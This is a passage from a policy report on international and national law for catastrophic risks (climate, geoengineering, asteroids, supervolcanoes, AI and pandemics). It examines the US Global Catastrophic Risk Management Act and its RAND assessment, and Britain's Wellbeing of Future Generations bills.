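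The Court also found that customary international law requires every state to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Customary law grows out of what states do and accept as law. It applies independently of the climate treaties, so the United States cannot escape this duty by leaving the Paris Agreement. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct and pay for the damage, but the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage. That will be difficult because nearly two hundred countries have contributed to the warming.

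The opinion is not binding, but judges and negotiators can rely on it as an authoritative account of binding law. It may also help with extreme outcomes, because the Court considers the probability and the severity of harm together when deciding whether a risk of significant harm exists. A government therefore could not dismiss a disaster just because it is unlikely. This test is clearer than the "foreseeable and material" test in the American state laws on AI. The judges called climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions", but they did not define "existential", and the duties they described do not depend on a threat of human extinction.

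### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could reduce some of the risks of climate change. But if a war or another disaster suddenly ended a large programme, the warming it had offset would return within years. One country could start such a programme alone, and no treaty deals directly with solar geoengineering.

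The closest binding rule on geoengineering is a 1976 convention that bans hostile environmental modification. Its preamble endorses peaceful uses, so it would not stop a government that wanted to cool the planet for everyone's benefit. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked states to avoid large-scale geoengineering until there was enough science to justify it, but Rhodes and Kemp note that the decision is not binding and that the United States is not a party to that convention. The customary duty to prevent harm to the climate, which the ICJ has recognised, might apply, but a government could argue that its programme was preventing harm, and no court has decided the question.

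Governments have made little progress on regulating solar geoengineering since 2019. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, they could not even agree to set up a group of experts to study it. Some American states have acted on their own. In 2025, Florida made geoengineering and weather modification a crime, with fines of up to $100,000. However, a state law cannot stop particles released elsewhere from drifting over Florida.

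### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The international system for asteroids works fairly well with hardly any binding law. The UN's committee on outer space oversees two voluntary groups: a network of observatories that issues warnings, and a group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect an asteroid. The warning network was tested in early 2025, when astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%. The network notified governments, and further observations then ruled out an impact. NASA had already changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

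Cooperation on asteroids is easier than on nuclear weapons because no country gains from an impact and countries give up little by sharing observations. But it depends heavily on American money and telescopes, and no treaty would prevent the United States from withdrawing them. Rhodes and Kemp found much less planning for a failed deflection.

In 2005 the US Congress passed a statute ordering NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline, partly because it lacked the money for a dedicated space telescope, and it faced no penalty for missing it. Two older treaties could obstruct a last-resort nuclear mission against an asteroid. One bans nuclear explosions in outer space and the other bans stationing nuclear weapons there, so the mission might need a special agreement at very short notice.

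Governments give supervolcanoes less attention than asteroids, although supervolcanic eruptions are more frequent. Rhodes and Kemp give a rate of about one eruption every 17,000 years, compared with one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Nobody can prevent an eruption, so the useful measures are monitoring, evacuation and secure food supplies. No international organization is responsible for managing volcanic risk, countries use different alert levels, and some dangerous volcanoes have too few instruments. In 2019 Congress set up a national system to monitor American volcanoes and warn people nearby, but the system is not meant to secure the world's food supply if an eruption ruins harvests for several years.

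### Artificial intelligence

In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that directly governed the development of AI with human-level or greater abilities. Since then, there has been more new law on AI than on any other hazard in the two surveys.

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organization separate from the European Union (EU), opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to take effect. Governments can apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with companies by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it imposes no fines. It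 arguably covers a loss of control over AI, since that would damage democracy, but it does not mention extinction or global catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A risk is systemic if it arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, with a significant effect on the EU market. The harm may be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. It presumes that a model has these advanced abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the laws of California and New York. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists four risks to assess: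 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market. On paper, this is stronger enforcement than the nuclear or biological treaties provide against a powerful state. But it applies only to companies that offer models in the EU. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that built a dangerous system for its own armed forces would face no comparable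 rule.

### After a catastrophe

A large asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. One international plan for storing, producing and sharing food could cover all three, but no treaty requires one. The UN's main framework for disasters, the Sendai Framework of 2015, is not legally binding, and Rhodes and Kemp observe that it concentrates on natural disasters well below the global scale. It assumes that unharmed countries can help the others. A worldwide crop failure might leave no country unharmed, and governments would be tempted to ban food exports.

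The table shows the position in December 2026. "General aid only" means that survivors would depend on ordinary disaster relief.

| Hazard | Binding rule? | Verification? | Penalty? | Plan for the aftermath? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, against the spread of weapons; no limit on US and Russian strategic arsenals | IAEA inspections in states without weapons | Security Council sanctions, subject to veto | Help for victims, but only from parties to the prohibition treaty |
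| Biological weapons | Yes, a complete ban | No | Prison for individuals; Security Council action against states, subject to veto | A promise to assist a state that is attacked |
| Pandemics | Yes, the International Health Regulations; the 2025 agreement is not in force | Mostly governments' own reports | No | Recovery of health systems, once the 2025 agreement is in force |
| Climate change | Yes, to submit plans and take proper care to prevent harm | Reports and expert review | No fines; compensation possible in principle | None for abrupt or extreme change |
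| Solar geoengineering | Only against hostile use | No | None internationally | No |
| Asteroids | None internationally; NASA has a duty to search | Voluntary sharing of observations | No | General aid only |
| Supervolcanoes | None internationally | Voluntary monitoring | No | General aid only |
| AI | Yes, in the EU and some American states | In the EU, company tests that the Commission can check | Fines | No |

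## The United States law requiring a catastrophic risk assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and one of its agencies, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to assess catastrophic hazards together instead of one at a time. They must also plan how Americans would get food, water and shelter after a disaster that overwhelmed every level of government. An assessment appeared in 2024, but there is no public record of the plan.

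### From Senate bill to defence act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. Michael McCaul and Dina Titus introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives that July. Two former members of Congress, Carson and Rogers, argued for it in an opinion article. Agencies already worked on individual threats, such as NASA on asteroids and the health department on pandemics, but with different priorities and resources. Nobody in government had assessed or planned for the threats as a group.

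Portman's version of the bill would have put the president in charge, with 90 days to set up an interagency committee chaired jointly by a presidential representative and a senior FEMA official. Under the text printed by the U.S. Senate, the president would have had a year to assess the risks and another 180 days to report on whether the government could keep functioning after a global catastrophe. The president would also have had a year to write a public strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs.

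The Senate's homeland security committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 3 August 2022. According to the Senate's December report, the amendment incorporated technical advice from agencies and added members to the interagency committee. It also turned the strategy into an annex to existing emergency plans, which removed the one-year deadline.

Peters and Portman were meanwhile trying to pass their text through the defence authorization act. Congress passes such an act almost every year, and senators often attach bills to it that would otherwise never reach a vote. On 11 October 2022 they submitted their text, which no longer included the interagency committee, as part of a long amendment to the defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2022). The president signed the defence act, with a further revised version of the text, on 23 December. The U.S. Senate never voted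 on S. 4488, which had reached its calendar ten days before the signing.

| | Senate bill, June 2022 | Amendment, October 2022 | Act, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The president, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting FEMA and others | The Secretary and FEMA's administrator, together with other agencies |
| Later assessments | None | Every ten years | Every ten years |
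| Period for forecasting whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Review of early-warning systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of whether government could keep functioning | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for the strategy on basic needs | One year | None | None |
| Duty to publish the strategy | Yes | No | No |

Good Judgment Open's forecasting contest *Will federal legislation providing for the establishment of a US interagency committee* (2022) closed with the answer "No" nine days after the Act became law, presumably because the Act did not create such a committee.

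Losing the committee matters because the White House can settle disputes between departments, while the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the Department of Energy, which know most about nuclear weapons. But presidents often neglect committees they have inherited, and Congress can question a named Secretary more easily than a president. Losing the review of government continuity is harder to defend. Carson and Rogers had called continuity planning the "last line of defense" and presented the review as half the purpose of the bill.

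### What the Act requires

The Act is now codified at sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Section 821 defines existential risk and global catastrophic risk. It also defines a "catastrophic incident", which the emergency plans must cover, as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". A hurricane that destroyed one large city could qualify, so the plans must also cover disasters far smaller than a global catastrophe.

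Section 822 requires the Secretary and FEMA's administrator to coordinate the assessment with senior representatives of sixteen officials or groups of officials, including the president's national security adviser, the secretaries of state, defence and energy, and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The list omits the Secretary of Agriculture, despite the danger to harvests, and the Director of National Intelligence, who would have sat on Portman's proposed committee. The Secretary and the administrator may add anyone they consider appropriate.

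Under section 823, the first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. It goes to four committees, two in each chamber, and must contain:

- experts' estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences;
- analyses of the most concerning threats, with separate estimates for each "where reasonably feasible and credible";
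- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- technical assessments, with explanations for lay readers;
- an account of what limits the assessment and how research, money or new powers could help;
- a forecast of whether and why the risk will change significantly in the next ten years;
- proposals for better assessments, and recommendations for legislation where appropriate.

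Congress required estimates for individual threats only where they are feasible and credible, but it required the cumulative 30-year estimate without that condition.

Section 824 requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency operational plans for emergencies. One of these plans, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, sets out how agencies coordinate their work after a disaster. Each annex must include a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophic incident. The strategy must explain how the government would meet basic needs, work with states and charities, and get help from allies. It must also encourage people to prepare so that they can manage for a time without government relief.

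The U.S. Code requires planners to assume, among other things, that the disaster has destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions are far more severe than those in an ordinary hurricane plan, but the law does not require planners to assume that harvests have failed or that allies are in equal difficulty.

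The Act sets no deadline for adding the annex, but FEMA's administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of its addition. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must report to Congress on how it went. The Secretary must also recommend preparations and any new powers that agencies need.

Under section 825, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to "coordinate and facilitate" the assessments and reports. If another department refuses to share its analysis, the Secretary can only try to persuade it or complain to the White House.

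The Act does not require anyone to reduce a risk. If the assessment found a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade, the Secretary could comply by reporting the figure to Congress without acting on it. The Act sets no penalty for a late or incomplete report and creates no right to sue. It also provides no money, and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what agencies would have to spend from their ordinary budgets to carry out the Senate bill. The June 2022 bill required an unclassified assessment, but the final Act does not require the Secretary to make anything public.

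### The RAND assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy research organization, runs for the department. The resulting study is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). RAND announced it on 31 October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due, in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (RAND, 2024). The study carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so its publication alone did not fulfil the Secretary's duty to report.

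The team reviewed unclassified studies of six hazards. For each hazard, it asked what causes it, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade and what people could do about it. The team considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes losses of health and of control over one's surroundings. The last two could apply to a permanent dictatorship, although Congress defined existential risk as extinction alone.

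| Hazard | Likelihood | Worst consequences | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilize society or disempower humanity | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m across: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Destruction of a city, a country or the global ecosystem, possibly with human extinction | Steady or falling | Geological record and astronomical observation |
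| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possibly extinction | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems; potentially catastrophic above 4°C | Rising | Good for near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points |
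| Pandemics | No single figure | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Rising | Strong that natural outbreaks will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Damage to the environment, then social instability and deaths | Steady or falling | Clear that eruptions happen; limited on timing, place and global effects |

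Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing. They attributed changes in the risk to four factors: the pace and nature of technological change, the quality of international governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and the way hazards affect one another.

The study does not provide the cumulative 30-year estimate that Congress required, and the team did not include that estimate in its list of tasks. The researchers say they did not make probabilities central because the evidence for several hazards is so thin that they would have little confidence in any figure, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also think that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed.

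A single number for the risk over 30 years would have meant little, as rough arithmetic shows. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10^-5, so the chance over 30 years is about 30 × 6.7 × 10^-5, or 0.2%. The chance of an impact by a three-kilometre asteroid over the same period is about three in a million. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war range from close to zero to above 80% for the century. If the annual chance p is constant, an 80% chance over a century means that (1 − p)^100 = 0.2. The chance of avoiding war for 30 years is then 0.2^0.3, or about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of war.

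If these three hazards were independent, the chance of at least one event would be 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each. The result would range from about 0.2% to almost 40%, depending on the estimate for nuclear war. This range excludes pandemics, climate change and AI, and not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. The hazards also affect one another, so the formula would be wrong. Even so, publishing such a range would have shown Congress that most of the uncertainty comes from human decisions and that better data on volcanoes would hardly reduce it.

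The study is also narrower than the "comprehensive list" that section 823 requires. Congress listed hazards only as examples, but the researchers limited the study to them and chose AI and synthetic biology to represent emerging technologies. They used severe solar storms, which could disable electricity grids, to illustrate ways of managing risk, but did not assess how likely or harmful these storms are. They focused on direct effects, although famine and social collapse could kill more people than the original disaster. They also had low confidence in what is currently known about whether humanity would recover from a collapse of civilization.

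In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke praised the study and pointed out that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. He quotes passages in which the researchers considered one proposed threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a quarter of the population. They knew of no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event on that scale, and thought that even deaths over a whole century would fall short of it. This is good evidence against treating climate change as a likely cause of extinction, but weaker evidence against it causing a global catastrophe, for which Congress set a much lower threshold.

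The Act requires a new assessment every ten years, but Pielke would like one every year or two. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes, but it is far too long for AI. The AI systems that existed when the RAND team did its work are already obsolete, and the next report is not due until December 2033.

### What has happened since 2024

There is no public record of the annex, or of a report to Congress by the Secretary under the Act. The department may have sent Congress the RAND study or a separate report privately, since it has no duty to publish one. For the annex, the lack of a record is stronger evidence that none was written, because FEMA publishes other annexes to the same plans, such as the *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (April 2025). But officials could have restricted this one. The Department of Homeland Security kept the detailed supplement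 to an earlier annex on catastrophes, the *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004), for official use only.

If the annex does not exist, neither the exercise nor the report that must follow it is due yet, so FEMA can be years away from testing a strategy without having missed a deadline.

FEMA's other work on risk does not fill the gap. The National Preparedness Report (FEMA, 2024) covers domestic preparedness and refers readers to the intelligence agencies for international threats. FEMA's National Risk Index compares the risk from natural hazards in different American communities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the index in September 2026 and found that FEMA had only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment and information quality (GAO, *Disaster Risk*, 2026). This audit did not concern the 2022 Act, which gives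 GAO no role in checking compliance.

FEMA's future has been uncertain for much of this time. In 2025 President Trump ordered a panel to report on how to change the agency. He extended the deadline from that December to March 2026, and a shutdown of Homeland Security then delayed the report further, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026). The panel's proposals would shift more of the burden of disaster aid to state and local agencies, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. In September 2026 the agency's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on its scope that essentially redefined emergency management, according to Gardner's *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (2026).

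These changes do not repeal the Act, and no public evidence shows that they delayed the annex, but they conflict with the Act's assumptions. Section 824 requires planners to prepare for a disaster in which state and local governments can barely function, so the annex would have to cover more if policy relied more on those governments. The State Department has also taken over the work of the US Agency for International Development, one of the partners named in section 822.

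FEMA leads the federal response to disasters that the president declares under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief statute. The president or the Secretary may also ask it to coordinate the response to other incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. If FEMA's leaders take a narrower view of its mission and see unusual catastrophes as somebody else's responsibility, they also have little reason to spend scarce staff time on an annex that has no deadline or budget.

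### Assessment and action

Carson and Rogers supported the bill because they saw assessment as the first step towards protection: "We can't defend against threats that are not well understood." This is clearly true of asteroids, since a space agency can only deflect an object that astronomers have found. A joint assessment can also help a government divide money between hazards, which is hard for agencies that each study only one. For example, the RAND team found little evidence on engineered pandemics, which is a good reason to fund research on them.

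The opposing worry is that politicians order an assessment to appear to act. A report is cheap and offends almost nobody, whereas a national food reserve costs billions and limiting a dangerous technology makes enemies. Officials may then ignore the report or withhold it. A member of the team behind an earlier federal study, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, complained to Congress in *SNRA FAQ* (2019) that the department had kept the work "behind closed doors". In *Substantiation of assertions in email text* (2021), the same official alleges that the study had ranked pandemics among the top risks since 2011, and that its suppression left the country unprepared for COVID-19. These are one insider's allegations. Tight budgets could also explain the shortages in the national medical stockpile, so publishing the study might not have been enough to fill it.

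Some kinds of action do not require an assessment first. Planners do not need to know the probability of nuclear war to work out how to distribute food without electricity, and section 824 already specifies what they should assume has failed. Probabilities affect how much to spend on such a plan, but a basic version would be useful after several different disasters. Willis and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend developing plans where the evidence is adequate, but also adapting plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. If governments followed only the first recommendation, they would do least about AI and engineered pandemics, where the evidence is weakest and the risk appears to be rising.

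So far the Act has produced a useful public study and no visible preparation. That fits the worry about substitution, but there is no sign that FEMA would have planned for a global famine if Congress had never asked for an assessment. A more direct explanation is that the Act set a deadline for the study, which was published late, but none for the other duties, which have led to nothing the public can see. While the bill was before Congress, the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* argued that the officials who assessed the risks should also keep the resulting plans up to date. Congress could make that more likely by restoring the one-year deadline and the duty to publish the strategy, both of which were in the bill Portman and Peters first introduced.

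## Britain's future generations bills and its risk register

British ministers publish a risk register, but unlike American officials under the 2022 Act, they have no statutory duty to assess existential or global catastrophic risk. The closest attempt to create one was Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which the House of Lords passed in February 2022 but which never became law.

### Emergency law and the register

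The main British statute on emergencies is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. This definition would cover both a global catastrophe that threatened Britain and a flood in one town.

The Act requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies, make plans and warn the public. It puts no equivalent duty on central government, although a county council can do very little about nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Ministers may also make temporary emergency regulations. These lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, so keeping them in force depends on Parliament still being able to meet.

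The government has published the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, since 2008 as a matter of policy. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact. When Bird wrote the explanatory notes to the 2022 bill, the register covered only the next two years. Since the 2023 edition, officials have assessed malicious threats such as terrorism over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five.

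A longer period matters most for growing risks, such as those from AI, and less for rare natural hazards. The annual chance of a supereruption that Willis and colleagues used for the American assessment implies a probability of about 0.01% over two years, 0.03% over five and 0.17% over 25, all of which a minister who looked only at likelihood would probably ignore.

The register's impact scale has a similar weakness. Its highest category begins at just over 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, so human extinction would fall in the same category as the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths. Officials can describe the difference in words, but both would get the same impact score.

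A House of Lords committee examined this system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021. It found the government's approach too centralized and secretive, and thought officials gave too little attention to unlikely but very damaging events. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The government chose a smaller change and appointed a Head of Resilience within the Cabinet Office.

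The government published its Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 with a separate analysis of chronic risks, which are long-term problems that the register's short periods are poorly suited to. The analysis partly addresses the complaint about time horizons. But the plan is a policy document, so it creates no legal duty to assess rare catastrophes, and a later government can drop it.

### Five versions of a bill

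Lord Bird and allies in both Houses introduced the bill repeatedly, changing it as they went.

| First reading | House and sponsor | What was distinctive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2019 | Lords: Baroness Jones, for Lord Bird | Wellbeing goals written into the bill; a single commissioner | Lapsed before the December 2019 election |
| 8 January 2020 | Lords: Lord Bird | Duties on companies as well as public bodies | Second reading on 13 March 2020; lapsed |
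| 24 March 2020 | Commons: Caroline Lucas, under the Ten Minute Rule | A citizens' assembly to recommend the goals | Lapsed |
| 20 May 2021 | Lords: Lord Bird | A commission instead of a single commissioner | Passed the Lords on 4 February 2022; lapsed in the Commons |
| 8 July 2022 | Lords: Lord Bird | Largely the same as the 2021 bill | Lapsed without a second reading |

The 2021 bill passed the Lords easily, partly because no one proposed an amendment. The House therefore skipped the committee stage, in which members normally examine a bill clause by clause. Thirty-six peers had spoken at second reading, almost all in favour of the bill's aims. The debates appear in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), a copy of the official record.

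According to UK Parliament, the bill reached the Commons on 8 February 2022, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it. Its second reading was due on 6 May, but the bill lapsed when the session ended on 28 April. A parallel Commons bill from Fell lapsed in the same session.

Nobody appears to have revived the bill since the 2022 version lapsed in October 2023. Lord Bird has moved on to a Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill, which Westminster Brief lists at first reading in the 2025–26 session. The United Nations adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is soft law and does not require Parliament to pass a future generations bill.

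### How the bill would have worked

The last version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, would have required ministers to complete a public consultation, called a "national conversation", within nine months of the Act coming into force. A coordinating body would then have recommended national wellbeing goals, and the Secretary of State would have set them in regulations that both Houses had to approve. The bill did not specify the goals, so the public might have chosen protection from catastrophe or only better housing, schools and air.

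Each public body would then have set objectives designed to contribute as much as possible to the national goals, and would have had a duty to meet them. Government departments would have had six months to set theirs after a general election or a change of prime minister. In pursuing their objectives, public bodies would have had to balance short-term and long-term needs, consider prevention, and take account of the need to forecast emerging risks.

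A public body that proposed a change in spending, taxation or policy would also have had to publish a "future generations impact assessment", or explain why it did not need one. The assessment had to look at least 25 years ahead. If it found that the change would harm the body's objectives, the body had to explain how it would reduce that harm, but could still make the change. Changes made for national security or defence were exempt, so a government could have enlarged Britain's nuclear arsenal without publishing an assessment.

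Clause 16, the provision closest to existential risk, required a "futures and forecasting report" within a year of each general election. The report had to assess risks over at least 25 years and include each department's plans to "prevent, manage and prepare for" their consequences. That goes further than the American Act, which requires a strategy for helping civilians after a disaster but no plan for preventing one. Ministers could leave out material if publishing it would harm national security.

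The explanatory notes state that a new prime minister would also have triggered this report, but clause 16 mentions only a general election. Britain changed prime minister twice between the elections of December 2019 and July 2024, and under the clause's wording neither change would have required a new report.

The bill created a Future Generations Commission to oversee public bodies. The prime minister would appoint its members for seven years, after both Houses had approved the candidates. The Commission could review a public body and make recommendations. The body would have to take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it had a good reason not to or chose another course, and it would have to publish its reasons. If a body failed in its duties, the Commission could investigate and apply to the High Court, or its Scottish equivalent, for an order.

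Members of the public could sue too. The barrister Gethin Thomas (2020), in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, noted that the Lucas version let "a person" bring a case without any particular standing requirement and allowed a year to do so, compared with three months in ordinary judicial review. The 2022 version kept both features. Courts could grant any remedy they thought just, including a fine payable to the Commission.

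But these special powers did not extend to clause 16, so the provision most relevant to catastrophe was also one of the hardest to enforce. The clauses on investigations and lawsuits refer only to a body's duties to set and meet its wellbeing objectives and to respond to recommendations. If ministers had published a report that ignored engineered pandemics, a campaigner could have tried ordinary judicial review, but could have used the bill's easier route only if a department had already made pandemic prevention one of its objectives.

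A new committee of six peers and six MPs would also have examined bills for their long-term effects. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster of the public finances, would have had to estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse", the only disaster the bill names that approaches a catastrophic scale. One minister in each department would have had a duty to promote the interests of future generations.

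### The sponsors' case

Lord Bird's argument was mainly about prevention. He told the Lords that a new MP had asked him what the bill would do for a constituent in desperate trouble. He replied "Nothing," then asked what would have happened if the MP's predecessors had dealt with the problem earlier. FDSD, a charity that helped draft the bill, reports in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022) that he compared his approach to building a fence at the top of a cliff rather than keeping an ambulance at the bottom.

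The explanatory notes add that parents' concern for their children cannot make up for future people's lack of a vote, because that concern weakens over generations, while the effects of some policies last for centuries. The notes also consider the objection that nobody knows what future people will want, and cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who replied that some needs are predictable and that people will not want toxic chemicals or foul air, however their tastes change. The same reply applies to global catastrophes, since the survivors of a nuclear winter would need food whatever else they valued.

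Caroline Lucas presented the Commons bill the day after the first COVID-19 lockdown began. Thomas reports that she urged the government to "work harder to predict and prepare for the existential risks we face", and named pandemics and the climate crisis. She used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom or the US Congress, because neither COVID-19 nor the likely course of climate change threatened human extinction.

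The astronomer Lord Rees made a case closer to the academic argument. In Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2020), he supported extending the risk register's horizon and paying an "insurance premium" now against global threats that might emerge a century from now. He complained that investment decisions discount the future so steeply that almost nothing after about 2050 counts.

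Lord Whitty made a similar point the following year, citing official discount rates that had usually been around 8%. At that rate, £1 trillion of damage in a hundred years has a present value of £1 trillion divided by 1.08^100, or about £455 million, which would justify very little spending to prevent it. But by 2021 the Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, already used lower rates: 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for the next 45 and 2.5% after that. These give a present value of about £51 billion. Discounting at these rates still reduces the weight given to distant disasters, but much less than Lord Whitty's figure suggests.

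Lord True, speaking for the government, accepted the bill's aims but objected to how it would pursue them. He argued that a powerful commission whose members served for seven years might entrench one view of the future, when elected politicians ought to debate it, and that departments might leave long-term thinking to the commission. He could not see how courts would enforce the bill's duties, and he pointed out that officials already had Green Book guidance to consider wider social benefits.

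Lord True's worry about courts was reasonable, because a judge would struggle to decide whether a new railway meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". His claim that existing practice was enough is weaker. The Lords committee on extreme risks reached the opposite conclusion five months later, and the Green Book is guidance that ministers can rewrite.

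Lord Lilley objected to any sacrifice for posterity. He argued that future generations will probably be much richer, so costly climate policies take from the poor of today to benefit wealthier people later. This argument is serious when applied to gradual harm in a growing economy, but it has less force when applied to global catastrophe, since a collapse of civilization would end the growth that is supposed to make future people rich.

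### Whether wellbeing would crowd out catastrophe

In *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, Larks and John Myers thought it dangerous to leave existential risk out of the operative clauses when the other duties were so broad. They expected well-off people to dominate the national conversation and the Commission to follow the concerns of the politically influential. To reduce existential risk, they wrote, it would be better to design an institution specifically for that purpose.

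The bill's text partly supports this. It required ministers preparing the clause 16 report to take account of the UN's sustainable development goals and the advice of three expert bodies, two on climate change and one on biodiversity. They also had to consider the views of people aged 11 to 25. The bill named no expert source on pandemics, nuclear war or AI. Officials who followed this list would have had plenty of material on environmental decline but might have had to look elsewhere for material on other risks.

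In the second reading debate, peers wanted the bill to help with child poverty, obesity, housing, financial education and collective bargaining, and one hoped to add a ban on smacking children. Many of these are good causes, but they all affect people who are alive now and can campaign, unlike the people who might die in an engineered pandemic in 2050.

The bill's broad scope had a political advantage. According to FDSD, more than 70 MPs supported the bill, and Big Issue lists backers from five parties. One was Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A bill confined to human extinction might have attracted fewer supporters, because few constituents ask their MP about it. Lord Bird may have needed the wider aims to get clause 16 through the Lords.

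Larks and Myers thought that clause 16 could be useful, but they doubted that better reports would be enough. The Cabinet Office's existing assessments had failed to prepare Britain for COVID-19, although a pandemic fell well within their two-year horizon. COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence for looking 25 years ahead and much stronger evidence for making departments act on what they already know. Clause 16 required departments to publish plans, but no clause required departments to fund or implement them.

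They also feared that the bill could increase risk. A government facing a new disease must buy equipment and fund research quickly, and extra duties and impact assessments would give lawyers more grounds to challenge those decisions. The danger is real but probably small, since Parliament could add an emergency exemption. Larks and Myers preferred a Chief Risk Officer with a dedicated office, as proposed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The Lords committee had recommended something similar. Such an office would not have to divide its attention between risk and issues like housing or obesity, though it could still neglect catastrophes in favour of floods and strikes.

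### The evidence from Wales

Lord Bird said he had "stolen" the bill from Wales. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 took effect in 2016 and originally covered 44 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils and health boards. They must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales describes these as covering prosperity, health, environmental resilience, equality, communities, language and heritage, and Wales's role in the world. The goals do not include avoiding a global catastrophe, although doing so would help with all seven.

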